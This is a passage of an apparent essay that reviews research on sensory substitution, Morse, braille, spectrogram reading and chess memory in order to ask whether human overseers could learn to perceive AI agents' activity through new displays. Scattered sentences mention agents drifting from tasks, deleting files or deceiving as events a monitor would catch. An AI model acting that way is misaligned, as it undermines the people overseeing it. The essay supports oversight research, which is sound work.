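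Moving the camera also changed the experience. People described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. White and colleagues suggest that people attribute a signal to the outside world if it changes with their own movements, and otherwise to themselves.

Practised users relied less on moving the camera. They could quickly judge the direction of stripes with the camera still, but they nearly always scanned the checkerboard to tell which edge was nearer. So moving the camera seems to matter most while people are learning and for judgements that are ambiguous from a single view.

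Someone watching a recorded stream of activations is like the sitter with the fixed camera. The nearest equivalent to turning the wheels would be to change the model's input, for instance by rewording a request, and watch how the display changes. Nobody has tested whether that speeds up learning, but it would be easy to try. Correcting learners' mistakes is harder, because in real oversight the truth about a suspicious session may come out weeks later or never. Training on recorded runs with known faults would allow immediate correction.

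### Pictures in sound

The Dutch engineer Peter Meijer sent images through the ears instead. *An Experimental System for Auditory Image Representations* (Meijer, 1992) describes a portable computer that turned camera pictures into sound. It became the vOICe (the capitals sound like "Oh, I see"). According to IEEE Spectrum's *Sight for Sore Ears*, the computer takes one 64-by-64-pixel picture a second and scans it from left to right, playing each column as a chord. Higher pixels produce higher tones. Brighter pixels produce louder ones, with 16 levels of brightness, and black pixels are silent. A white line rising from left to right sounds like a rising whistle.

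Meijer showed that a computer could rebuild the picture from the sound, so the encoder preserved the information. He did not determine how much of that information a person could hear.

The physics of sound limits how detailed the picture can be. A listener or machine needs roughly 1/f seconds to distinguish two tones f hertz apart. If a one-second scan has 60 columns, each column lasts a sixtieth of a second, so its tones must be about 60 hertz apart, and a range of 5,000 hertz has room for about 83 of them. A more careful calculation in the vOICe's documentation, *Image to Sound Mapping*, gives a maximum of about 60 by 60 pixels. A sharper picture needs a slower scan, which is a problem for anyone who must react within seconds.

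People can understand some of the image-to-sound code without practice. Kim and Zatorre (2008) compared sighted people who had brief training with others who had only heard the rules explained. Both groups matched images to sounds better than chance, and the trained group did no better than the other. The rule that high pitch means "up" is apparently easy to grasp.

Learning to perceive fine detail through sound takes months. Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi (2012), in *‘Visual’ Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, tested the acuity of nine blind people, eight of them blind from birth, after 32.5 to 101 hours of one-to-one training at two hours a week. The participants heard pictures of the letter E converted into sound and had to identify which of four ways its arms pointed, as the letters got smaller. Their acuity ranged from 20/600 to 20/200,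 where 20/200 means that a person must stand 20 feet away to see what a normal eye sees from 200. Five of the nine did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness. For comparison, a retinal implant then in development had reached 20/1000.

That is a remarkable result for software and a pair of headphones, but the participants, who hadn't been told to hurry, took about nine seconds per answer. *How well do you see what you hear?*, a later test with sighted beginners, points out that every participant in the earlier study was both blind and highly trained, so we can't tell how much of their scores came from the device, from practice, or from changes that blindness causes in the brain. A training programme for overseers would have the same problem if it tested only its graduates.

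### How much can the skin carry?

Before building a vest that would let deaf people feel speech, Scott Novich and David Eagleman measured how well people tell vibrations apart. Novich and Eagleman (2015), in *Using space and time to encode vibrotactile information*, strapped nine small motors to the lower backs of ten people, in a square of three by three with 2.5 centimetres between neighbours. They compared three ways of making eight different patterns:

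- a single motor buzzed at one of eight strengths;
- three motors buzzed together, in one of eight arrangements;
- three motors buzzed one after another, so that the vibration swept across the back in one of eight ways.

Each pattern lasted 45, 90 or 135 milliseconds. Participants had two minutes to try out the patterns of one kind, then named the pattern in each of 192 trials, choosing from the list of eight.

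Novich and Eagleman scored the answers in bits, by a subtraction like the one used for typing: the uncertainty about which pattern the motors had played, minus what remained once the participant had answered. Perfect answers would give log₂ 8 = 3 bits per pattern. Someone who named half the patterns correctly and spread their mistakes evenly would get

3 − 1 − 0.5 log₂ 7 ≈ 0.6 bits,

where the 1 is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right and the last term is the uncertainty about which other pattern it was if not.

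Sweeps conveyed 0.69 bits on average, strengths 0.60 and fixed arrangements only 0.15. People could distinguish little more than "weak" from "strong". They did better on longer sweeps, but duration made no difference for the other patterns.

A second experiment suggests why the fixed arrangements did so badly. Fifteen people felt two patterns at once and said whether they had felt one or two. They usually reported two when the patterns were about 4 centimetres apart, and did so over 80 per cent of the time at 6 centimetres. The motors in the first experiment were much closer together than that. The test was lenient, though, because every trial contained two patterns, so a participant who always answered "two" would have had a perfect score.

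Novich and Eagleman estimate from these results that one such square of motors could deliver at least 10 bits per second, and that 25 squares spread over the torso might deliver 250. Spoken English needs about 60 bits per second, counting only its speech sounds. The estimate assumes that patterns could follow each other without a pause and that the wearer could use all the squares at once. The experiment tested neither assumption. Participants felt one pattern at a time and answered at their own pace.

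The paper also discusses an older result that shows how much the pauses can matter. In 1984 Cholewiak and Craig found that people could identify ten patterns on the skin even when each lasted 4 milliseconds. Dividing log₂ 10 by 0.004 seconds gives about 830 bits per second. But when the patterns came in sequences, even of only two, the rate was about 5 bits per second. The isolated patterns, like the tones played at 500 a second in the previous section, show only how brief a signal can be.

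The person who did best on the sweeps had worn the vest before, and got 1.1 to 1.65 bits from the shortest sweeps. Practice may have helped, but this is only one person.

### Sounds on the wrist

Eagleman's laboratory later shrank the vest to a vibrating wristband, sold by the company Neosensory. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* (Eagleman and Perrotta, 2023) describes how it helps deaf and hard-of-hearing people recognise sounds. The article comes from people with ties to the company. In a month-long study, wearers felt one of 14 everyday sounds as a pattern on the wrist and chose the sound from three options. They were right 70 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent for guessing, and the best score was 95 per cent. They improved significantly over the month, and younger people tended to do better.

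Speech was harder. In the same study, people felt two words on the skin and judged whether they were the same. They were right 70 per cent of the time on average with very different words, such as "house" and "zip", and 62 per cent with "house" and "mouse". Guessing would give 50 per cent. If they mistook matching words for different ones as often as the reverse, 62 per cent amounts to about 0.04 bits per pair of words. The wristband can signal that the doorbell has rung, but on its own it is far from conveying a conversation.

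In a newer experiment, people could tell more speech sounds apart when a device passed on only the strongest parts of the signal. Fletcher, Verschuur and Akis (2025), in *Spectral peak picking improves tactile speech perception*, tested 26 people with no known hearing loss, using a single vibrating device on the wrist. Their encoder split speech into eight bands of pitch and turned each band into a vibration at a different frequency. People told speech sounds apart 65 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. When the encoder passed on only the two strongest bands at each moment, they reached 73 per cent. Fletcher and colleagues think that vibrations arriving together partly mask one another, so dropping the weaker ones makes the rest clearer.

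None of that gain came from practice, because participants went through the whole set twice and scored 69.7 per cent the first time and 69.2 per cent the second. Changing the encoder immediately produced an improvement that many wearers might need weeks to achieve.

However, sending less can make some sounds harder to identify. With only the strongest band, the overall score stayed at 73 per cent, but accuracy on the hissing consonants made without the voice fell by 19 points because the encoder had discarded what distinguishes them. A sparse display for overseers might likewise make one kind of fault much harder to find, even while raising the average score.

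### Senses that nobody has

Sensory augmentation is closer to the overseer's situation, because people have no natural sense for what an AI agent is doing. The classic example is a belt that always vibrates on the side facing north. In *Beyond sensory substitution* (2005), Saskia Nagel and colleagues had four people wear one for six weeks. They did better on navigation tasks with the belt, but their performance varied when its signal conflicted with their other senses. Two also said their experience of space had changed.

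Later studies also differ in whether they measure what wearers feel or what they can do. König and colleagues (2016) found that people who trained with a belt for seven weeks perceived space differently and trusted their sense of direction more. An organisation should not accept that kind of trust as evidence from its overseers. Schmidt and colleagues (2023) measured performance by training 27 people with the belt for six weeks, then letting them and a group without belts explore a virtual town for two and a half hours. Afterwards, the belt wearers pointed to places in the town more accurately. The other group had neither the belt nor the training, so we can't tell how well an untrained person would have done with a belt on.

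The belt conveys little information. With 16 vibrators, it can indicate 16 directions, or 4 bits, and the signal changes only when the wearer turns. But the signal is always present and leaves the eyes free. If an encoder could reduce an agent's drift from its task to a direction or a strength, a belt or wristband could convey it, though computing the drift would again be the hard part.

Experiments on monkeys went further and bypassed the senses. Dadarlat, O'Doherty and Sabes (2015) implanted electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch and the position of the body. The pattern of stimulation encoded where an unseen target lay relative to the monkey's hand. The experimenters invented this code, and it meant nothing to the monkeys at first. During training, moving dots on a screen gave the same information, so the monkeys could learn the new signal alongside one they could already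 use. Eventually they could reach the target accurately using the stimulation alone.

When both signals were present, the monkeys combined them about as well as is mathematically possible. If two independent estimates have error variances σ₁² and σ₂², the best combination weights each by its reliability and has a variance of

σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

If two signals are equally reliable and their errors are independent, combining them halves the variance, which makes the typical error about 29 per cent smaller. So a learned signal can be worth having even when it is no more reliable than what the person already sees.

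This is the best support so far for the idea behind the text sense, which also pairs an unknown code with a known signal until the learner no longer needs the known one. But the monkeys' signal had advantages that a passage of text lacks. It consisted of just a direction and a distance, it changed smoothly as the hand moved, and the monkeys could tell from a missed reach that they had misread it.

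### Fractions of a bit

The response times in these studies allow a rough comparison with the ten bits per second in the previous section. The figures below are calculated from the reported accuracy and time per answer, assuming that people spread their mistakes evenly.

| Task | Through | Seconds per answer | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of stripes | skin | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Direction of stripes, same dots | eyes | 1.1 | 0.9 |
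| Tilt of a checkerboard | skin | 8.4 | 0.13 |
| Tilt of a checkerboard, same dots | eyes | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Naming one of 25 familiar objects | skin | 10 | 0.5 |
| Direction of a letter E | ears | 9.2 | at most 0.2 |

These rates are very low, partly because the questions were so simple. The answer to "up or across?" gives at most one bit, and the sighted group was slow by this measure too. The skin can do better in other tasks. According to *Methodology for Maximizing Information Transmission of Haptic Devices*, people who read print through a device that vibrates letter shapes onto the fingertip have reached 5 to 13 bits per second. The highest rates came from two sighted people whom their experimenters called "extraordinary". A laboratory display for three fingers reached 12 bits per second. The best rates through touch are therefore close to the typists' ten bits per second.

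The dental chair could deliver at most 24,000 bits per second (400 vibrators, on or off, sixty times a second) and the original vOICe about 16,000, while the eye's cones can transmit about 1.6 billion. But the people in the table used only a tiny fraction of the information the devices delivered, so adding vibrators or pixels would not by itself have made them much faster.

### Why hardly anyone wears one

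These devices work less well in the street than in the laboratory. A street corner is a much more complex scene than a table with three objects on it, and *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired* reports that the amount of data in outdoor tests of tactile vision easily overloaded the user. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that people with sensory impairments barely use the devices, either because of poor design or because using them takes so much mental effort.

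Sound-to-touch devices have the same trouble. *Auditory and vibrotactile interactions in perception of timbre acoustic features*, published in October 2025, still describes their real-world use as limited, and Fletcher and colleagues write that no one has yet developed a haptic hearing aid with proven benefit in daily life. But Eagleman says that people all over the world now wear his wristband. These claims can both be true, because people may well buy and like a device that alerts them to a running tap even if it hasn't passed a test of speech understanding.

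The successes outside the laboratory tend to be narrow. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues mention a blind man who did inspection and assembly work in an electronics factory. A camera replaced the microscope's eyepiece, and he felt its picture by pressing his abdomen against 100 vibrators clipped to the workbench. He examined the same kinds of parts every day, in a fixed position and good light. Overseeing one agent doing one repetitive job might resemble his work, but overseeing 949 sessions of open-ended research is more like the street corner.

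### Does the brain learn whatever it receives?

Eagleman and Perrotta take the optimistic view. They regard the brain as a general-purpose computing device that will try to decode any incoming data, so long as the data reflect something relevant about the outside world. They cite the range of signals people have learned, and brain scans in which vibrations on the wrist activate areas that normally process sound. After six months, one wearer of the wrist device told them that he no longer had to feel a buzz and then interpret it, and said, "I perceive the sound in my head." They acknowledge that nobody can verify such a report.

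Some of their examples are weaker than they look. In an unpublished trial, a blind man wore a vibrating vest connected to sensors that tracked everything in an office, and he could find his way around immediately, with no learning. But a computer had already worked out the route, and the vest signaled which way to walk. The trial therefore shows how good an encoder can be, but it provides little evidence about what a brain can decode.

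Neuroscientists also disagree about what the scans mean. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed ten famous cases of supposed rewiring. They argue that after an injury or the loss of a sense, a brain area strengthens connections and abilities it already had rather than taking over new functions. They explain the effects of training the same way. For instance, a blind person's visual cortex may respond to touch because it always received some input from touch that vision had drowned out.

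One experiment shows how hard it is to infer an experience from a brain scan. Kupers and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate the visual cortex of people who had trained with a device that presents images on the tongue. Four of thirteen blind participants felt a tingle on the tongue.

This dispute matters less for overseers than for blind people, since an overseer with working eyes and ears has no unused sensory cortex. Overseers need to know which signals people can learn, and the sharpest criticism on that question comes from Deroy and Auvray (2012). *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* rejects the idea that these devices give people a new sense. Users remain slower and less accurate than people with the natural sense, need more effort, and have not shown that they can keep track of several objects at once. Brown and Proulx (2016) similarly treat people's limited capacity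 to process information as a constraint that device designers must work around. Deroy and Auvray doubt that better hardware will close the gap, because they think learning to use a device is like learning to read.

A child who learns to read already understands speech, and learns to connect written marks with words they know by ear. In the same way, someone who recognises a right angle through the vOICe already knows what a right angle is, and learns to connect a new sound with it. This would explain why explicit teaching helps so much, and why people identify new objects faster when they have trained on others in the same category.

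The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that people who have trained with a device on some objects can recognise others they have never met through it, and can cope when the objects are turned or when the display moves to another part of the body. They have therefore learned more than a list of which signal goes with which object. This does not count against Deroy and Auvray's comparison with reading, because readers can also sound out a word they have never seen. The belt does not count against it either, because its wearers knew what north was before they could feel it.

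A person who learned to recognise something through a device without any prior concept of it would be evidence against Deroy and Auvray, who knew of no test of this in 2012. This is the most important test for displays of activations. An overseer knows what it means for an agent to repeat itself, leave its task or delete a file, and could probably learn to feel or hear those events. If a model's activations contain patterns that correspond to no human idea, the overseer would have to form the idea from the display, and nobody has learned to do that with any of the devices in this section.

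Even people who become fluent in a new sense may lack the intuition that advocates hope for. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues found that experienced blind users could recognise a wife's or girlfriend's face through the skin, but were upset that it stirred no feeling in them. The researchers compared this to swearing in a language learned as an adult. An overseer who has learned to recognise the pattern that signals deception may feel no alarm when it appears, and would then need a rule about when to act.

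The comparison with reading is more hopeful than Deroy and Auvray suggest. Print is also an artificial code that means nothing to a beginner, yet ordinary readers take in 20 bits per second or more from it, faster than with any device described here. Those readers have had years of daily practice, whereas the most experienced users of the vOICe in the acuity study had had 101 hours of practice.

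## Why do some codes become fluent while others stay slow?

Some codes stay slower than print even after years of daily practice. Commercial radio operators listened to Morse code for whole careers, yet even the experts sent and received only 30 to 40 words a minute, according to Cooper, Gaitenby and Nye in *Evolution of Reading Machines for the Blind* (1984). An ordinary reader reads 240 words a minute. A display of what AI agents are doing would also be a code, so before anyone spends hundreds of hours learning one, it is worth knowing which kinds of code have become fast with practice.

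### Morse and its plateaus

Morse code represents each letter by a pattern of short and long signals. In 1897, William Bryan and Noble Harter published some of psychology's first learning curves, from their study of telegraph students in Indiana. The students' sending improved quickly and then levelled off. Their receiving improved more slowly and could stall for weeks, just below the speed they needed for a job on a main line, before improving again.

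In 1899 Bryan and Harter described a telegraphy student who was tested regularly on separate letters, unconnected words and ordinary sentences. The student eventually became much faster at sentences than at the other two. Bryan and Harter concluded that telegraphers learn letters first, then words, then phrases, and that they get stuck while letters still take up the attention needed for words.

Many later learners showed no plateau at all, as Fred Keller pointed out in *The Phantom Plateau* (1958), but the dispute continued in Popular Electronics' *How to Break the 10-Words-Per-Minute Code Barrier* (1974). In *The Art & Skill of Radio-Telegraphy*, Pierpont says a good operator can write messages down at 15 to 25 words a minute and converse at up to 35. Plateaus may come partly from how people start. In a later edition, *The Art and Skill of Radio Telegraphy*, Pierpont describes learners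 who, like him, memorised the code as printed dots and dashes. They have to turn each sound into a picture and the picture into a letter, and most get stuck at ten words a minute or less.

Bryan and Harter found that expert telegraphers preferred to write six to twelve words behind the signal, so that later words could help them make sense of earlier ones. At 35 words a minute, ten words is a delay of 17 seconds. An overseer who became fluent in the same way might understand an agent's actions very well, but too late to stop them.

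People can't speed up by recognising larger units, such as words, when the message contains none. The US Army trained people to copy encrypted Morse, in which the letters form no words. Mullins (1992) reports in *Motor Control in Keyboard Tasks and Research on Morse Code Copy* that the training worked but was slow, and many trainees dropped out. In her experiments, people took longer to say a letter aloud than to type it, although saying it is usually easier. This suggests that overseers should practise with the controls they will use on the job.

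### An alphabet of sounds

In 1944 the US government asked Haskins Laboratories, a small research institute in New York, to work on a machine that would read print to blinded veterans. Shankweiler and Fowler recount the project in *Seeking a Reading Machine for the Blind and Discovering the Speech Code*. The physicist Franklin Cooper and the psychologist Alvin Liberman expected any set of sounds to work, as long as people could tell them apart. Each letter would have its own sound, and listeners would learn this "sound alphabet" as children learn print. They believed speech worked the same way.

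The Optophone, a British invention of 1912, turned print into sound. It moved five spots of light, one above another, along a line of print. Each spot had its own musical note, which sounded when the spot crossed black ink, so every letter produced a short run of notes and chords. One blind woman, Mary Jameson, reached about 60 words a minute, but most users read fewer than five even after much practice and kept confusing a, e, o and c.

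The Haskins team then simulated eight such machines and tested how quickly people learned to recognise eight common four-letter words. For comparison, a speaker read the same words in Wuhzi, an invented language that swapped each vowel for another vowel and each consonant for another consonant. Learners recognised the Wuhzi words almost perfectly within 15 to 20 trials but did much worse with every machine.

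People stayed slow on the reading machines even after long practice. Cooper and colleagues describe a trial in which people spent 90 hours learning to read sentences from children's schoolbooks through a hand-held scanner. They reached 4.2 words a minute on average and did not improve significantly in the second half of the training. At the electronics company RCA, one blind reader continued with a modernised Optophone until he stopped improving, at 20 words a minute after about 190 hours. Haskins Laboratories concedes in its own history, *Legacy*, that none of its sound codes could carry text at more than a tenth of the usual speed of speech.

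Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a sense can keep r separate events per second apart and in order, and a word takes n events, the fastest possible rate in words per minute is

R = 60 r / n.

People can hear about 12 to 15 separate sounds per second before the sounds start to merge. The Optophone needed about three chords per letter, or 15 for a five-letter word, so its limit was 48 to 60 words a minute. Morse also uses about three signals per letter, so its limit is about the same. The estimate is rough, since Ted McElroy set a Morse record of 75 words a minute in 1939, but it explains why professional Morse operators stayed far below the speed of reading print.

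The merging also made letters at higher speeds sound different from the ones people had practised, so what they had learned at low speed did not carry over. Anyone who plans to train overseers on slowed-down recordings should check early that the patterns stay recognisable at full speed.

### Codes for the skin

The psychologist Frank Geldard tested an alphabet of vibrations. Five vibrators on the chest, each with three strengths and three durations, gave 45 signals for letters, digits and a few common words. Each letter took one vibration, while a letter in Morse takes three dots or dashes. In *Adventures in Tactile Literacy* (1957), he reported that people learned the letters in about 12 hours and that his best learner followed sentences at 38 words a minute. That is close to a professional's speed in Morse, reached with far less practice.

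The Optacon, the fingertip device mentioned earlier, went on sale in the early 1970s. The reader moved a small camera along a line of print with one hand while 144 vibrating pins drew the shape of each letter under a finger of the other. By its makers' accounts, people typically read around 10 words a minute after a course of about 50 hours, and 30 to 60 after long use. Still, it let blind people read ordinary printed mail and bills without help, which braille cannot do.

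Braille is faster. Emerson Foulke's 1982 review of the research put experienced readers at about 100 words a minute, and the best read about twice as fast. But braille is hard to learn late in life, and fewer than a tenth of legally blind Americans read it, according to Tan, Reed and colleagues in *Acquisition of 500 English Words through a TActile Phonemic Sleeve (TAPS)* (2020).

Some people who are deaf and blind understand speech by touch, with a method called Tadoma. They place a hand on the speaker's face, with the thumb on the lips, the fingers across the cheek and the little finger on the throat. Tan and colleagues report that after years of learning, Tadoma users identify only about 40 per cent of isolated one-syllable words, but about 80 per cent of the key words in conversation. They converse at 60 to 80 words a minute. They evidently use their knowledge of the language to fill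 in much of what they miss by touch.

Tan and colleagues built a sleeve with 24 vibrators around the forearm and a separate vibration pattern for each of 39 English speech sounds, or phonemes. The patterns are based on how the mouth makes the sounds. Consonants made at the front of the mouth are felt near the wrist and those made at the back near the elbow, while vowels are felt as vibrations moving along or around the arm. Ten newcomers learned the sounds and then up to 500 words, in sessions spread over three to seven weeks. Nine completed the course, and after 4.5 to 8 hours of learning they typed 65 per cent of the words correctly on average.

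If their mistakes were spread evenly, each word conveyed

log₂ 500 − 0.93 − 0.35 log₂ 499 ≈ 4.9 bits,

where 0.93 is the uncertainty about whether an answer was right. That is a lot for a few hours of practice, and far more than the wristband conveyed in its speech test. However, the wristband received raw sound, whereas the researchers had already transcribed the sleeve's words into phonemes. The sleeve presented words at about 36 a minute, but one at a time, and waited for an answer. Nobody in the study read running text at that speed.

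| Code | Hours of practice | Words per minute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haskins sound alphabet | 90 | 4.2 | Cooper and colleagues |
| Optophone, most users | "much practice" | under 5 | Shankweiler and Fowler |
| Optophone, Mary Jameson | years | about 60 | Shankweiler and Fowler |
| RCA machine, one blind reader | 190 | 20 | Cooper and colleagues |
| Morse by ear, expert operators | years | 30–40 | Cooper and colleagues |
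| Morse as vibration, two experienced operators | years by ear | about 20 | Tan and colleagues |
| Geldard's vibration alphabet, best learner | 12 for the letters, more for words | 38 | Geldard |
| Optacon, after a course | about 50 | about 10 | its makers |
| Optacon, practised users | hundreds | 30–60 | its makers |
| Phonemic sleeve, single words | 4.5–8 | 36 (speed of presentation) | Tan and colleagues |
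| Tadoma | years | 60–80 | Tan and colleagues |
| Braille, experienced readers | years | about 100 | Foulke |

The rates come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable, but hours of practice predict them poorly. The Haskins learners practised for at least ten times as long as people with the sleeve, yet could barely read a sentence.

How people divided up the sleeve's code made a large difference to how well they learned it. In an earlier experiment, Tan and colleagues gave two groups of twelve people 100 minutes each, spread over ten days, to learn 100 words. One group started with phonemes and the other with whole words. Half of the phoneme group learned at least 80 words. Only two people in the word group did, and both said they had worked out the phonemes early on. The other ten levelled off at about 44 words. The "text sense" proposal pairs whole passages with whole patterns,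 so its learners would be in the same position as the word group, except that their patterns might not have parts to discover.

### Why speech escapes the limit

An ordinary speaker produces well over ten speech sounds a second, and listeners keep up without effort. Cooper and Liberman eventually found that these sounds overlap, because the tongue and lips start on the next sound before they finish the last. Liberman (1980) explains in *This Week's Citation Classic* that a single acoustic feature carries information about several successive phonemes at once. Fewer separate events reach the ear per word, but the same phoneme takes a different form in each context, and the listener needs a "special decoder" to recover it.

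Liberman discovered the overlap between speech sounds by accident, while using a machine that turned pictures of speech into sound. He pulled a hand-painted picture of the words "never kill a snake" back and forth through it, looking for the l in "kill", but no part of the picture sounded like an l on its own. His team had already tried cutting letter sounds from recordings and joining them into new sentences, which nobody could understand. When they cut up a sentence and put the pieces back in their original order, it sounded normal.

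The machine that Liberman used for this search, the Pattern Playback, allowed an unusually clean comparison between the ear and the eye because it played pictures of speech, called spectrograms, as sound. A spectrogram shows time from left to right, pitch from bottom to top and louder sound as darker marks. Cooper and colleagues report that untrained listeners understood about 95 per cent of the speech the machine played from real spectrograms, and about 85 per cent from simplified copies painted by hand. People without training usually couldn't read the same pictures by eye, even though the pictures held enough information for listeners to understand most of the speech.

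It is less clear whether the ear's advantage is innate or learned. Every listener had decades of practice with speech, and the Wuhzi words, though new, consisted of familiar English sounds, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of overlapping sounds from that of a lifetime's experience. The theory has also changed. *Perception of the Speech Code Revisited*, written fifty years later by Carol Fowler and two of Liberman's original co-authors, argues that speech is alphabetic after all. Neither point changes the practical result that a code that sounded like speech was easy to learn and the others weren't.

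### Learning to read spectrograms

Victor Zue, a speech scientist at MIT, learned through practice to read speech from spectrograms, which many researchers had thought impossible. He had studied spectrograms for 2,000 to 2,500 hours over several years when Cole, Rudnicky, Zue and Reddy tested him for *Speech as Patterns on Paper* (1980). He had to label the sounds in sentences he had never heard, some of them nonsense so that he couldn't guess from the meaning. He found about 97 per cent of the speech sounds, and about 85 per cent of his labels agreed with those of trained phoneticians who had listened to the recordings.

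But Zue took minutes to read sentences that last a few seconds. He worked from one part of the picture to the next, using what he knew of how neighbouring sounds alter each other. After a d, for example, one of the dark bands in the spectrogram rises in some syllables and falls in others, depending on the vowel. These bands all point back to about 1,800 hertz, where there may be no mark at all. So a reader has to work out that the sound is a d, although a listener hears the same consonant every time.

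Recognising whole words from a short list is much easier. Greene, Pisoni and Carrell (1984) trained eight beginners on spectrograms of 50 words. After about 20 hours, the beginners named more than 95 per cent of the words correctly, but only 76 per cent when the spectrograms showed another man saying the same words. Overseers who had learned the patterns of one AI model could expect a similar or larger drop when its developer released the next model.

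### Speech at several times the normal speed

The strongest evidence that practice can raise a person's rate comes from blind people who use screen readers, programs that read text aloud in a synthetic voice. Many increase the speed over the years. Dietrich, Hertrich and Ackermann (2013) studied such listeners in Germany and report that they can learn to understand up to about 22 syllables per second, compared with about 8 for untrained listeners.

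Twenty-two syllables per second would be 880 words a minute in English, at one and a half syllables per word. Each syllable contains two or three phonemes, so these listeners were following about 44 to 66 phonemes per second, several times the 12 to 15 separate sounds per second that the ear can keep apart. Any sound alphabet played at that speed would turn into a buzz.

At the earlier estimate of one bit per letter, 880 words a minute is about 73 bits per second, higher than any rate in Zheng and Meister's survey. That is probably too high, because listeners in these tests heard only one sentence before repeating it and could keep working it out after the voice stopped. A 15-word sentence lasts about one second at this speed. If the listener needs two more seconds to understand it, the rate falls to 25 bits per second, about the same as for reading.

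Sighted people may not learn to follow speech as fast as blind people can. Dietrich and colleagues found that fast speech activated the visual cortex of their blind listeners, a region that sighted people use for vision. But sighted people do adapt. Dupoux and Green (1997) compressed recorded sentences to less than half their length and found that ordinary listeners understood them better after hearing only ten or twenty. Learning to follow spoken summaries at two or three times normal speed would be useful to an overseer, who could listen on any phone while looking at a screen.

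### Why speed reading disappoints

Speed-reading courses promise a similar gain for print, but speed readers understand less. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviews the evidence, including an experiment in which graduates of a speed-reading course did no better on details and difficult passages than untrained people told to skim.

Speed-reading methods mostly try to cut down on eye movements, but Rayner and colleagues estimate that these take up no more than about a tenth of reading time. Most of the rest is spent recognising words and putting sentences together. Apps that flash one word at a time in the same spot remove the need to move the eyes, but they also stop readers from glancing back at a phrase they have misunderstood, and comprehension suffers.

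People new to fast speech have trouble making out the words, and practice removes that trouble. Adults who read well have already overcome it in print, so they can only speed up by understanding faster or by skipping things. Studies of fast listening and fast reading are hard to compare because the listeners repeat one short sentence, which is much easier than answering questions about a long passage, as the readers do. Someone who can make out speech at 22 syllables per second may still fail to follow an argument at that speed. Tests of overseers who listen or read fast should therefore include questions about the content, especially details that seemed unimportant at the time.

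Rayner and colleagues recommend skimming when the reader only needs the gist or is looking for something specific. They found that the surest way to read faster with good comprehension is to become more skilled with the language, for instance by learning more words. For an overseer, that would mean learning more about the agent's work.

### Slow codes, fast codes and an exception

Nearly all these codes build on language that the learner already knows. *From perceptual to lexico‐semantic analysis*, a brain-imaging study of Morse learners, compares their task to learning to read, as Deroy and Auvray did for sensory substitution. That knowledge explains why people can learn such codes in weeks, but not why Morse is so much slower than speech. The fast codes also deliver each word in only a few separate events, or in overlapping events that the receiving sense can already tell apart.

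People become fluent in print even though letters are arbitrary and separate, as the Haskins sounds were, and nobody is born able to decode them. Letters lie side by side, and the eye takes in seven to nine at a glance, so a word often arrives as one event. Braille is harder to explain because the finger meets its letters one after another. But each braille letter is a single event, while the Optophone needed three chords per letter. At five events per word, if the finger could keep as many events apart as the ear, the formula gives a limit of 144 to 180 words a minute, not far below what the best braille readers achieve.

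The phonemic sleeve needs only about three patterns per word, so it should have plenty of room to get faster. It is slow because each pattern lasts up to 0.4 seconds and is followed by a pause. In *Improving Tactile Codes for Increased Speech Communication Rates*, Martinez, Tan and Reed shortened the most common patterns and added ten abbreviations for frequent pairs of sounds.

A familiar language and a compact signal are evidently not enough for fluency if the learner has no ready way to decode that kind of pattern. Spectrograms represent a language the reader knows, the eye can take in a whole word at once, and people understand the same information immediately when they hear it. Yet nearly everyone who tried to read them failed, and even Zue never read them at anything like the speed of speech. Someone who grew up with spectrograms and spent as many years on them as people spend on print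 might read them fluently, but nobody has tried this.

A video of a model's activations is more like a spectrogram than print. It would contain a lot of overlapping information, and no human sense has had practice with it. A display of events that a program has recognised, such as "deleted a file" or "repeated a failed step", would be more like the sleeve, which people learned in hours, but it would omit anything the program didn't recognise. A specialist might learn to label activations as accurately as Zue labelled speech, and could take minutes over each example if the oversight didn't need to be fast. But 2,000 hours of study takes nearly two years at 20 hours a week, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

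## What do experts take in that beginners miss?

A chess master can look at a game in progress for five seconds, turn away and set up most of the position from memory. A beginner given the same five seconds can place about four pieces. Both saw the same board for the same time, so the difference must come from what the master has learned to recognise over years of play. An overseer who knew an agent's work equally well might also see more at a glance, without having to learn a new code.

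### Five seconds at a chessboard

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what makes chess masters strong. He found that they consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. He also found that they could rebuild a position of about 25 pieces almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. The positions came from around the 21st move of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. After five seconds, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces over the board at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. (Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random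 boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.)

Chase and Simon explained the result by chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as single units. Short-term memory holds only a handful of units, and for a beginner each piece on its square takes up one. For a master, a castled king with its pawns and a nearby knight can be a single unit. Chase and Simon filmed the players' hands to find where each chunk began and ended. Players placed pieces that belonged together in quick succession and paused for more than two seconds between groups. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings, or clusters of pieces of one colour.

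The results did not fit the theory neatly. The master's chunks were only slightly larger than the beginner's, averaging 2.5 pieces against 1.9. The master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 against 5.3, although the theory predicted that everyone would hold about the same number. When Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon repeated the experiment for *Expert Chess Memory*, their masters used much larger chunks. The chunks in 1973 may have been smaller because the players moved real pieces, and a hand can pick up only a few at once.

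Gobet and Simon added a larger kind of unit, the template. A template has a fixed core, such as the pawns and pieces that nearly always stand in the same places after a certain opening, and open slots that the player fills with the details of the current game. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* reports that masters can recall several boards shown one after another, and that a distracting task in between hardly affects their recall. A short-term memory with seven places could not do this, but templates explain it because they are stored in long-term memory.

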